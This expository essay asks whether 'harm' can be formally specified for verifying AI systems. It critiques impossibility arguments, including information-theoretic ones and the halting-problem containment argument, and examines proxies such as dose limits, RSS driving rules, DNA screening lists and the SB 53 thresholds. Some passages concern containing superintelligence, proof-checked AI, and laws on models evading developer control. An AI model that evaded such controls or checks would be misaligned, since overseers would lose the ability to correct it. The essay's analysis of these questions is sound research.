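Moral particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the most radical, reject the view that morality consists of principles. Their main argument is *holism* about reasons, the claim that a fact which counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. The humour is often a reason to make the remark, but it may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive. Harm seems to work similarly. Distress usually makes an experience worse, but the distress of watching a tragedy may help make the evening good.

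Holism is compatible with principles, because a principle can state how a fact's significance varies. On one reading of Kant, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour only when the categorical imperative, his supreme moral principle, allows it, so a single rule determines how the significance of happiness varies from case to case. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any such principles would be "cosmic accidents". His opponents deny this, but the dispute matters little to a specification writer, because a verifier needs a rule that gives the right verdicts, whether or not the rule explains them.

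Richard Holton's version of particularism is closer to a claim about specifications. He holds that every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. His principles contain the clause "that's it", which means that no other principle overrides this one in the circumstances. For example, if an act is a lie, and that's it, then the act is wrong. A programmer could write a rule against recommending sodium bromide as a seasoning in the same form, but a computer could apply the clause only if it had a finite list of the other rules to check. If Holton is right, no finite specification is complete. But the claim that the list of principles never ends needs its own support. Holism does not provide it, because a reason can vary with context even if the list of exceptions is finite.

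The two philosophical arguments are connected. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who accepts shapelessness must also accept a radical form of holism and particularism. Doubts about particularism therefore count against shapelessness too.

Supervenience even guarantees, in a weak sense, that a definition exists. Someone could in principle list every complete description of a harmful situation and join the descriptions with "or". Both sides refuse to count the result as a moral principle, because it is "massively disjunctive" and full of irrelevant detail, and it explains nothing. But a verifier does not need an explanation. If a world model has finitely many states, and those states include everything that harm depends on, a table with one verdict for each state is a complete definition. It is unclear whether anyone could write a shorter one.

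### What finite learners must have learned

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that moral words do follow patterns in descriptive facts. They describe how such facts can change a moral judgement more than once. For example, we judge an act wrong when we learn that it broke a promise, right when we learn that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and wrong again when we learn that many more lives were lost as a result.

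People learn such a word from finitely many examples, but they go on to apply it to cases they have never met. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that the best explanation is that learners have picked up something the cases have in common. It may be very complex, and it may take the form "this feature or that feature or a third".

Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defends shapelessness with four challenges to this explanation:

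- **Learnability.** Garfield argues that people could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear, yet nobody has produced a convincing one even for the word "game".
- **Prototypes.** In Rosch's experiments, people took longer to identify penguins as birds than robins. This suggests that they compare new cases with typical examples and do not look for a feature that all birds share.
- **Defaults.** Horty explains competence as a grasp of generalisations with exceptions. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, and withdraws the inference on hearing that Tweety is a penguin.
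- **Shared responses.** On McDowell's view, people may group the cases together because they respond to them in the same way. A newcomer learns to do this by sharing the community's interests and sense of what matters.

These challenges weaken the claim that all the cases share a feature, but most of them still allow someone to write a specification. A rule that measures how closely a case resembles stored examples is a formula, and logicians have built formal systems for defaults. Tsu's example is jade, a name that covers two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. He dismisses "jadeite or nephrite" as a trivial common feature that no philosopher wants to deny, but a verifier can use it as a definition.

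McDowell's explanation is more troublesome. If shared human responses are all that unites the harmful cases, a computer would have to predict those responses, and there may be no quicker way to do so than to ask people. The intent behind a specification already consists of such responses, namely people's considered judgements. This does not prove that prediction is impossible, because, as Tsu points out, McDowell claims only that the cases themselves need not share a pattern, not that they cannot.

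### A pattern too long to write

Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, the pattern may be too long for anyone to write down. If a world model describes each case with 300 yes-or-no facts, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could build a table with a verdict for each case, so a usable definition would have to be much shorter.

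Most conceivable ways of sorting cases into harmful and harmless have no definition much shorter than a table listing every verdict. With *N* cases, the table takes *N* bits, one for each verdict, so there are 2ᴺ possible tables. There are less than a thousandth as many texts that are more than ten bits shorter than the table. Each text can define at most one way of sorting the cases, so fewer than one in a thousand ways has a definition that short.

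This shows what would follow if harm had no pattern, but the argument from finite learners is a reason to think it has one. Nobody learns the word "harm" by memorising 10⁹⁰ verdicts. If a person's judgements depend on what their brain has stored, some description of those judgements is no longer than a description of the brain. That is vastly shorter than the table, but it could still be much too long to write by hand. A neural network might store a pattern of similar length, but nobody could check the network's numbers by reading them, as they would a definition.

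*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result about reward functions, the scores that designers give a system to maximise. The result is a lower bound on how much information a reward function must contain about the true values of outcomes to be safe, and the paper concludes that this amount can be prohibitive. But the theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so that knowing how bad one outcome is reveals nothing about the others. Human judgements of harm are not independent in this way, since someone who knows that 10 grams of a poison is deadly can guess that 11 grams is too. The bound as it stands therefore does not apply to harm.

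Väyrynen makes clear that the shapelessness thesis concerns what is possible in principle, so it does not follow if the patterns are merely too complex to capture in language or thought. If harm has a long pattern, each well-chosen clause brings the definition closer to it, and the improvement should extend to new cases. But a clause that fixes one mistake gives no reason to expect better results elsewhere if there is no pattern.

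### Borderline, unforeseen and disputed cases

Jackson, Pettit and Smith allow that a competent speaker may find some cases indeterminate. Harm is vague, so it has borderline cases in which neither "yes" nor "no" is clearly right. A row of patients could range from no discomfort to severe pain, with each patient feeling slightly more than the last. The first patient has clearly suffered no harm and the final one clearly has, but no single step seems to mark where harm begins.

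A vague term can still be defined, because the definition can be vague in the same places. If "harmful" means "makes someone worse off", a borderline case of one will be a borderline case of the other. A formula that returns "yes" or "no" in every case cannot reproduce this, and adding a third value for borderline cases leaves the same problem, since it is also unclear where those cases start. But a line drawn anywhere within the borderline region contradicts nobody's firm judgement. A cautious author can draw it at the harmless end of that region and accept a few more false alarms.

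The rules for using a word can also fail to cover situations that nobody foresaw. In 1945 Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher associated with the Vienna Circle, called this possibility **open texture**. He imagined an animal that looked and behaved like a cat but grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. Our rules for the word "cat" do not settle whether this animal would be one. Open texture differs from vagueness because a word can have no borderline cases among the things people have met and still lack rules for things they have not. For example, before anyone could fabricate a realistic video of a real person, people had no settled view on whether such a video harms someone who never learns of it.

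If a new case has no right verdict until people reach one, a formula written beforehand is not wrong for failing to match it. But the formula will still return a verdict, which people may later reject. The formula's author can limit the system to familiar kinds of case and require human review of the rest, although recognising an unfamiliar case is itself hard. Waismann's examples make open texture plausible for most words about the physical world, but they do not prove that such a case will arise for every future definition of harm.

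Some surprises come from a change in the world rather than from open texture in the definition of harm. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes an AI system that helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction. The work seems harmless until a pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction. The same help might then serve someone who wants to cause disease. The world model would need correcting, but the definition of harm could stay the same.

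People also disagree about cases that are neither borderline nor new. Großmann argues that human values vary between people, conflict with one another and change over time, and that AI systems may change the values by which people later judge them. In his example, researchers tried to remove gender bias from the way a computer represents words. They removed the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", so somebody had to judge which links were harmful stereotypes.

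People's disagreement about harm is a reason to doubt that one definition will suit everybody, but it does not show that harm has no definition. If a hundred people each applied the word by a clear but different rule, there would be a hundred complete definitions, and the difficulty would be choosing among them. Großmann cites work by Eckersley that uses impossibility theorems about collective choice to argue that no single objective can meet every reasonable condition. Gabriel and Keeling propose relying on principles that come from a fair process, but Großmann objects that people must then agree on what makes a process fair. One can also require a system to be safe under several definitions at once. Researchers have to measure how much people actually disagree.

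### A theorem about information

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove mathematically that no specification can capture harm completely. The argument relies on two quantities. *Entropy*, written *H*, measures uncertainty in bits. If a case has probability *p* of being harmful, the entropy of the verdict is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This equals 1 bit when harmful and harmless are equally likely, and 0 when the answer is certain. *Mutual information* measures how much learning something else, such as what the specification implies about the case, reduces the uncertainty.

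Young writes *O* for the true classification of cases and *I* for the information in the specification. The theorem states that if harm is "external" to the specification, then

*I*(*O*; *I*) < *H*(*O*)

The expression on the left is the mutual information between the two. It can never exceed *H*(*O*), and it equals *H*(*O*) exactly when the specification leaves no doubt about any case. The only new claim is therefore that the mutual information is always less than *H*(*O*).

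The proof sketch has two steps. First, *O* is external to the specification, so it contains information that is not in *I*. Second, if the specification captured harm perfectly, *I* would fully determine *O*. That would contradict the first step, so perfect capture is impossible. But the first step assumes the conclusion, because *O* contains information that is not in *I* only if the specification leaves some verdict unsettled. Young's comparison of a specification to a map, which cannot contain everything about its territory, does not help, because a specification only has to give one verdict for each case, not reproduce the whole world.

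Perhaps "external" means only that the truth about harm does not depend on the specification. The theorem is then false, as a small example shows. Suppose a chatbot can give only four answers, all equally likely:

| Answer | Considered judgement | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Drink diluted bleach" | Harmful | Forbids |
| "Season your food with sodium bromide" | Harmful | Forbids |
| "Disinfect the sink with bleach" | Harmless | Permits |
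| "Season your food with herbs" | Harmless | Permits |

Half of the answers are harmful, so *H*(*O*) is 1 bit. The rule lists both harmful answers, so knowing what it implies about an answer removes all uncertainty about whether the answer is harmful, and the mutual information is also 1 bit. There is therefore no gap between the two quantities, even though harm is external to the rule in the ordinary sense that bleach is dangerous to drink whatever the rule contains.

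The result is the same if the uncertainty is about which classification is right. There are 16 ways to sort four answers into harmful and harmless. If all 16 are equally likely at first, *H*(*O*) is 4 bits, and a specification that gives the correct verdict on each answer supplies all 4 bits.

Young also defines *semantic entropy*, which measures how widely people's interpretations of a word vary. If some people take "harm" to mean physical injury and others include distress or financial loss, the semantic entropy is above zero. Young conjectures that no formal system can guarantee a match with the truth when semantic entropy is above zero. The supporting argument first infers that *H*(*O*) is also above zero, and then that there must be a gap. The four answers are a counterexample to the second inference, because their entropy is 1 bit and the gap is zero.

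A further conjecture is that no finite learning process can produce a full understanding of a word with semantic entropy. If this held for every learner, including people, nobody would fully understand the word "harm", and it would be unclear what the specification was failing to match.

Young's later paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), does not repair the proof. It derives the strict inequality from the externality of harm and the *data processing inequality*, a standard theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. A specification written from a study of people's judgements therefore cannot contain more information about harm than the judgements did, but it can contain just as much. Because the theorem allows equality, externality again has to exclude it, and the paper gives no new reason to think it does.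 Young acknowledges in *What is Harm?* that others could challenge the assumptions about external reference.

### The part of the gap that is real

A gap does exist when verdicts vary in a way that the specification cannot predict. Suppose that the majority would judge half of all cases harmful, but that the judge who looks at a case departs from the majority view 10 per cent of the time, at random. If the specification has to match the individual judge, the best it can do is to give the majority view. The uncertainty that remains is

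−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

The uncertainty is 1 bit before anyone consults the specification, and the specification can remove at most about 0.53 bits of it. More rules or more data would not reduce the remaining uncertainty, because nothing in the case predicts the dissent.

The size of this gap depends on what counts as the truth. If the truth is the majority's judgement, the same specification captures all of it and the gap is zero. The dissent also has to be random for the gap to be unavoidable. Suppose an answer harms one reader in ten, and the rule depends only on the text. The gap is again 0.47 bits, but it disappears if the rule can also refer to the circumstances that make those readers vulnerable. The mathematics establishes that a specification cannot capture differences that depend on chance or on information it leaves out.

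The relevant quantity for measuring such a gap is the uncertainty that remains once all the facts of a case are known. Young suggests estimating *H*(*O*) from human disagreement and describes 0.8 bits over 1,000 medical cases as high disagreement. But if judges agreed on every case and called about 24 per cent of them harmful, the entropy of their verdicts would also be 0.8 bits, although the remaining uncertainty would be zero.

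The size of the gap is also a poor guide to safety. Young proposes judging systems by the *safety-capability ratio*, which is the mutual information divided by *H*(*O*), and calls systems with a lower ratio more dangerous. A rule that forbids all four of the chatbot's answers has a ratio of 0, because its verdict is always the same, but it lets no harm through. A rule that forbids only the two harmless answers and permits the two harmful ones has the maximum ratio of 1, because reversing its verdict always gives the true one. The ratio measures whether the rule's verdicts are related to the true ones, not whether they agree, and it gives no extra weight to missed harm or severe harm.

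### The halting problem

Even with a perfect definition of harm, no program could decide, for every program and every input, whether running that program will harm people. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves this using a method from the theory of computation called *reduction*, showing that a solution to this problem would also solve one that has no solution.

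The unsolvable problem is the *halting problem*. Some programs finish and others run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always tell which will happen. The reduction has four steps:

1. Suppose that a program called Harm always gives a correct answer, in a finite time, to the question of whether a given program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *x*. Write a new program that runs *T* on *x* in isolation, where it can affect nobody, and then runs a routine that is certain to harm someone.
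3. The new program reaches the harmful routine only if *T* halts, so it harms someone if and only if *T* halts.
4. Give the new program to Harm. The answer reveals whether *T* halts on *x*. Since this works for every *T* and *x*, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So Harm cannot exist.

The proof assumes that some routine definitely harms people, and it includes no analysis of what harm is. The same steps work if the routine prints the letter A, so no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever print an A. Rice's theorem extends the result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. The argument therefore shows a limit on checking programs in general, and it gives no reason to think that harm is harder to define than printing a letter.

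Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully contain a superintelligence, meaning a machine far more intelligent than any human. They assume that such a machine could simulate any program, so predicting its behaviour would require solving the halting problem. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they think this cannot help with a superintelligence, which would use a fully general programming language and take the state of the world as its input.

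In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied that engineers need to check particular programs, not arbitrary ones. It gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Anybody can predict what this program will do, even if it is written in a fully general language. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers can also make programs easier to verify, and can design AI systems that do not run arbitrary subroutines.

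Advocates of provably safe AI likewise say that nobody has to verify general software, because designers can build each system with its proof in mind. They would also require an untrusted AI to supply a proof with any program it writes, so that a simple, trusted checker could reject the program if the proof failed.

This reply succeeds against the halting argument. The theorem rules out a checker that gives the correct answer for every program, but not one that approves a program only when it finds a proof of safety within an hour and rejects everything else. Relative to its definition of harm and its world model, such a checker never misses a harm, though the theorem guarantees that it rejects some harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues say that the best anyone can hope for is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", but all of the errors can be false alarms.

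The undecidability of the halting problem also depends on unlimited time and memory. Suppose a specification covers only harm within a year. A system that takes a limited number of steps per second can take only finitely many in that time, so if the world model is also finite, a checker could in principle simulate every possible run. In practice, there may be far too many runs to simulate.

CSER acknowledges that complex programs can have consequences that nobody predicts in practice. A proof of safety also requires an exact statement of what to prove. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, because both motors are in the model. Proving that the program never triggers an unknown fault in somebody else's database would require an accurate model of that database as well. It is an open question whether a very capable system could do its work under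 restrictions that make it verifiable, and the halting theorem does not settle it.

### Problems that are solvable but slow

Even when every case has an answer, some limits on checking remain. Großmann collects several results that show this. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so the time required probably grows exponentially with the network's size in the worst case. The problem is harder still for one idealised version of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. No finite set of tests can in general certify a property over an unlimited range of inputs. Großmann accepts that the general results are worst-case ones and do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

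Ambiguous wording can create a similar problem. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2025) describes a simplified task in which a system must find a consistent interpretation of its own instructions. Each ambiguous term has two meanings, and each constraint rules out certain combinations of meanings. Twenty such terms have more than a million possible interpretations, and each additional term doubles the number. Young proves that this task is NP-complete and infers that a system that responds quickly to a complex set of written principles cannot have checked them fully.

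That inference holds only for hard instances, and only if no fast method exists for NP-complete problems, as most computer scientists believe. Computers solve many large instances of such problems every day. An author can also make the task smaller by removing ambiguous terms or fixing their meanings beforehand. The result is a reason to distrust a system that claims to have checked its own compliance with vague instructions, but it does not show that the instructions have no correct interpretation.

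### Proved limits and asserted ones

Mathematicians have proved that no program can correctly classify every program as harmful or harmless, that most conceivable classifications have no short definition, and that no rule can predict verdicts that vary at random. None of these results depends on anything special about harm. Claims about harm itself, or about evaluative words in general, have weaker support. Nobody has proved that harm lacks a descriptive pattern, that no finite list of principles could cover it, or that a specification must lose information merely because harm is external to it. Vagueness and disagreement limit how closely one sharp formula can match everybody's judgement, but they do not show that every formula must miss serious harm.

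A safety guarantee does not need a complete definition of harm, because a conservative specification can avoid missing any harm by also flagging some harmless behaviour. None of the impossibility arguments establishes how much useful behaviour a specification can permit before it starts to miss harm, which is the harder question.

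## Writing a proxy by hand with thresholds, hazard lists and rules of conduct

Engineers and lawmakers who need a checkable safety requirement rarely wait for a full definition of harm. They write a proxy by hand, such as a maximum dose, a minimum distance between cars, a list of banned sequences or a number of deaths. Most of these proxies are at Level 3 on the scale of specifications, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties. They are checkable because they leave out part of what makes harm hard to define: the comparison with what would have happened otherwise, the circumstances of the person affected, or whole kinds of harm. These omissions account for much of the harm that the rules miss.

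### From harm to hazard

Safety engineers work backwards from harm to conditions that a machine can detect. Much of their vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, apply that vocabulary to advanced AI:

- A **hazard** is a potential source of harm.
- A **hazardous event** is an event that can cause harm.
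- **Risk** is the combination of the probability that harm occurs and its severity.

The guide defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, as Zhao explains in *此安全非彼安全* (2026), a paper on translating such terms into Chinese. A machine can be safe in this sense and still hurt people, as long as the harm is rare or mild enough for them to tolerate.

Some hospital pumps give a patient a dose of painkiller whenever she presses a button. The harm to avoid is that she stops breathing. The drug is a hazard, and too much of it entering her body within an hour is a hazardous event. An engineer estimates how likely and how serious an overdose would be at various limits, then picks a limit, say 10 mg in any hour. The pump then only has to measure the milligrams delivered, which is much easier than monitoring her health.

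Engineers prefer to eliminate a hazard. If they cannot, because the patient needs the drug, they make the hazardous event less likely or less severe, and someone has to accept the remaining risk. In Britain that risk has to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins and colleagues explain that the person responsible may stop once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. They also point out that the usual method of multiplying likelihood by severity fails for the worst outcomes. If human extinction counts as infinitely severe, even a tiny chance of it makes the risk infinite.

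### A set of forbidden states

A verifier needs the pump's limit as a formula. Let *B* be the set of all states of the world model in which the patient has received more than 10 mg in the past hour. The requirement that the system never enters *B* is easy to write in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things change over time:

□¬*B*

The symbol ¬ means "not" and □ means "always". A run of the system is a sequence of states, *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and the formula is true of a run if and only if none of these states belongs to *B*. Some authors write ¬◇*B* instead, where ◇ means "at some point". If the world model includes chance, the author can set a minimum probability, for example

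P(□¬*B* for one year) ≥ 0.999999

A verifier can prove □¬*B* without examining every possible run by finding a set of states that contains every starting state, contains no state in *B*, and has no step leading out of it. Every run starts in this set and stays there, so no run reaches *B*. For the pump, the set consists of all states in which the past hour's total is at most 10 mg. The total starts at zero, the passing of time can only lower it, and the controller blocks any dose that would take it above 10 mg. So the pump never enters *B*, provided that it delivers exactly what the controller orders. A leaking valve could make it deliver a different amount, so the world model should include the valve.

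The formula needs no utility function or default. It describes a single run, whereas counterfactual harm depends on both the actual run and one that did not happen. A violation also happens at a definite moment, so a monitor can detect it and shut the pump off.

The drawback is that the limit is the same for everyone. A frail patient whose kidneys clear the drug slowly may stop breathing after 8 mg, and the proxy would miss this harm. It also misses the suffering of a patient whose pump has jammed, because a pump that delivers nothing never enters *B*. The limit raises a false alarm for a cancer patient who has built up a tolerance and needs 12 mg. Raising the limit would reduce false alarms but miss more harm, and lowering it would do the reverse. A separate limit for each patient could reduce both errors, but the world model would then need the patient's weight, kidney function and past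 use of the drug, and somebody would have to decide how the limit depends on them.

Most machines have more than one hazard, so the author forbids a list of sets:

□¬(*B*₁ or *B*₂ or … or *B*ₙ)

The proof covers only the hazards on the list. Engineers usually list hazards that could cause physical or environmental harm, and increasingly some that could cause psychological harm. Feakins and colleagues think it is still unclear which hazards belong on the list for advanced AI and who should decide. A chatbot that flatters its users, for example, could reinforce their biases or harm them psychologically, but some definitions used in AI safety exclude such harms to focus on catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues also expect formal methods to be difficult to apply to general-purpose neural networks, so even when a list is easy to write, it may be hard to verify that a system avoids the hazards on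 it.

### Never to blame for a collision

A driving rule can forbid certain conduct instead of certain injuries. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) wanted a proof of safety because test driving could not provide enough evidence. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once per million hours of driving. If the public expects machines to be a thousand times safer, a developer would need about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, to show that a car meets that standard, and would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

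They could not use "no injury" as the requirement, because no car can guarantee it. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others on every side, can do nothing to ensure that none of them hits it. Forbidding that situation would mean never leaving the car park. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore turned to the *duty of care* in the law of negligence, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Their aim is a car that never causes an accident and is careful enough to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They formalise five rules:

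1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not take the right of way if others do not give it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum distance. It assumes the worst case that the author considers reasonable: the front car suddenly brakes hard, while the rear car keeps accelerating until its response time is over and only then brakes, fairly gently. If *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars and *ρ* is the response time, the safe distance is

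*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *v*_f² / 2*c*

or zero if this comes out negative. Here *a* is the most that the rear car accelerates during the response time, *b* is the least that it brakes afterwards, and *c* is the most that the front car brakes.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the response time is 1 second, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *c* is 8 m/s².

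| Part of the formula | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car at its original speed during the response time | 30 × 1 | 30 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | ½ × 2 × 1² | 1 m |
| Rear car braking from 32 m/s | 32² / (2 × 4) | 128 m |
| Front car braking from 30 m/s | 30² / (2 × 8) | −56.25 m |
| **Safe distance** | | **102.75 m** |

A gap below about 103 m counts as dangerous. Within 1 second of the gap becoming dangerous, the rear car must start braking at 4 m/s² or more and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that it never hits the front car works like the proof for the pump. The gap must become dangerous before any collision, and the formula ensures that a car which responds properly from that moment will stop in time. If the gap becomes safe and then dangerous again, the same reasoning applies.

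*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs of safety for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other. It analyses the two situations separately and assumes that a car must come to a full stop before changing from one to the other.

### Injuries that the driving rule permits

The guarantee depends on *c*, the hardest braking assumed for the front car. Suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. It stops after 45 m. A rear car that started 103 m behind and did only what the rule requires hits it at about 9.5 m/s (34 km/h). People could be hurt even though the rear car followed the rule.

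Its author can raise *c*, but this reduces traffic flow. The table below keeps the other values the same and assumes that each car is 5 m long.

| Hardest braking expected of the front car | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 84 m | 1,210 |
| 8 m/s² | 103 m | 1,000 |
| 10 m/s² | 114 m | 910 |
| No limit | 159 m | 660 |

In the last row, the rear car has to treat every car in front as already stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to choose the values.

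A car that keeps the distance rule can still be in other accidents, even when the front car brakes as expected. Another driver can hit it from behind or from the side. The car in front can roll backwards down a hill and hit it, though common sense blames the front car for that. Hard braking can throw an unbelted passenger forward, and the rule has variables for the positions and speeds of cars but none for the people inside. The rule also assumes that the car has perceived the road correctly, so its designers need a separate argument about the sensors.

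False alarms are common too. A car following 60 m behind another at this speed breaks the distance rule and has to slow down, although in most cases there would have been no collision. If the rear car did not accelerate and braked at least as hard as the one in front, 30 m would be enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected an even more cautious reading of the duty of care, under which a car could change lanes only into a gap so large that nobody else had to adjust, because they thought it would block traffic in most societies.

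Some omissions make the proof possible. When a driver approaches too fast from behind, the car in front could sometimes prevent a collision by speeding up. The distance rule doesn't require this, because the front car might also have to brake for someone ahead of it, and the two duties would conflict. Because the rule omits this duty, a car can work out its response to each neighbour separately and apply the strictest. Adding the duty would require the car to consider all the vehicles together, which takes more computation and a different kind of proof.

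The distance rule avoids some of the disputes that the causal definitions left open. In the example of Bob's autonomous car, which steered into a fence eight seconds before it would have hit a stationary car, the dispute was over whether alerting Bob counted as an option and what the default should be. At 30 m/s, the car would travel 240 m in eight seconds. The safe distance from a stationary car is 159 m under the values above, so the car had ample room to stop. The rule requires it to brake, regardless of what would have happened if it had done something else.

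But a car can be free of blame and still do harm. Immerman wanted an account of harm to be independent of obligation, so that a dog hit by a stone still counts as harmed even if throwing the stone was justified. RSS ties harm to obligation by design. If a blameless car and a careless car each break a pedestrian's leg, the injuries are the same, but only the careless car has violated the specification.

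### Listed sequences of DNA

For a DNA synthesiser, a machine that assembles strands of DNA to order, the formal condition is short. If *L* is a list of dangerous sequences, then for every strand *s* that the machine makes and every sequence *w* in *L*,

*w* is not part of *s*

The machine can check this before it starts, because comparing one text with a finite list always finishes. The world model needs to cover little beyond the machine, since the condition concerns only what the machine makes, not what happens afterwards. An engineer can also prove that the machine refuses everything on whatever list it holds, so adding a sequence doesn't require a new proof.

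That proof would still hold if every sequence on the list were harmless, and it gives no protection against a dangerous sequence missing from the list, such as one from a pathogen nobody has discovered. Exact matching can also miss a strand that does the same job as a listed one, because different DNA sequences can code for the same protein. The author can count near matches as matches, but the machine would refuse more harmless orders, because dangerous organisms often share long stretches of DNA with harmless relatives.

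The condition also doesn't depend on who wants the DNA or why. A vaccine laboratory may need a fragment of a listed virus, and refusing the order would be a false alarm. An exception for licensed laboratories would remove that error, but the specification would then require a contextual judgement about each customer, which the list was meant to avoid.

### Deaths and dollars

Laws on advanced AI often draw the line by the size of the harm. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires the larger developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". As set out in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in an archive of AI legislation, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially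 contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

- **more than 50 people** are killed or seriously injured; or
- property worth **over a billion dollars** is damaged or lost.

The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

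New York's RAISE Act now has the same thresholds and list of conduct, following the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. An earlier New York State Senate text used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 or more people or at least a billion dollars. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 also gives a threshold of more than 100 people. An incident that killed 60 people would have been below the threshold in both earlier texts but is above it in both laws, although the harm is the same.

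If *N* is the number of people killed or seriously injured in one incident and *D* is the damage in dollars, the core of the definition is

*N* > 50 or *D* > 1,000,000,000

After an incident, anyone with the figures can check whether a threshold set in deaths or dollars was crossed. Such a threshold also lets a legislature place duties on a few companies without first settling what harm is. Simplicity is an explicit aim elsewhere in SB 53. Each year, a state department must review who counts as a frontier developer and consider whether the definition is simple to apply and whether outsiders can verify the result. The review does not have to cover the death and dollar thresholds.

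Much harm falls below the threshold. An incident that kills 50 people and destroys property worth exactly a billion dollars does not cross it, because each figure has to exceed its own limit and the two are not added together. The case of the man who ate sodium bromide falls far below it. If the same advice poisoned a thousand people in separate homes, it would probably still not count, because the poisonings would hardly be a single incident and bad dietary advice is not on the list of conduct. SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risk rather than on more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and privacy concerns, according to the law firm Goodwin's alert *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

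Counting in dollars also gives more protection to expensive property. An attack that destroys 100,000 homes worth $5,000 each causes $500 million of damage and falls below the threshold if few people are hurt, while $1.1 billion of damage to a single data centre exceeds it. The threshold can also produce false alarms. If an AI system, acting without oversight, wrecked $1.1 billion worth of servers that a criminal group was about to use to shut down hospitals, many people would say it did no harm overall. The damage would still exceed the threshold, which doesn't account for what would have happened otherwise.

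Both laws do make one comparison with an alternative. They exclude the risk from information that a model gives out if that information is publicly accessible in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than such a model. This resembles the version of the bromide case in which a website would have suggested the same swap. But the exclusion depends only on whether the information was available, so the risk would not count even if the model gave someone decisive help that they would never have found alone.

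The numbers do not remove every informal term either. Neither law defines what it means to "materially contribute" to a death, so a court might have to settle the same questions about causation on which the causal definitions differ. The laws also set a lower threshold for some reports. Developers must report any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

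Feakins and colleagues question whether a threshold of this kind should decide what counts as a hazard. They mention a proposal that defines catastrophe as billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths. Suppose a developer gives two systems the wrong goal by the same mistake, but only one of them could do damage on that scale. It would be odd to call the mistake a hazard only in that system, since engineers look for hazards in order to deal with them before the damage grows. A threshold may be a reasonable way to decide which companies must file reports but a poor guide to which hazards they should look for.

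### Putting the missing parts back

An author who finds that a proxy misses too much can try to add back what it leaves out, but those parts are usually the ones that were hard to check.

| Proxy | What it leaves out | What the author would need to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on a dose | Differences between patients | A model of how each patient responds to the drug |
| Safe following distance | Injuries for which someone else is to blame | Predictions of what every nearby driver will do |
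| List of DNA sequences | The effects of unlisted sequences, and the customer's purpose | A model of human biology and evidence about the customer |
| Deaths and dollars | Harms that are small, scattered or hard to price | A common scale of severity for all kinds of harm |

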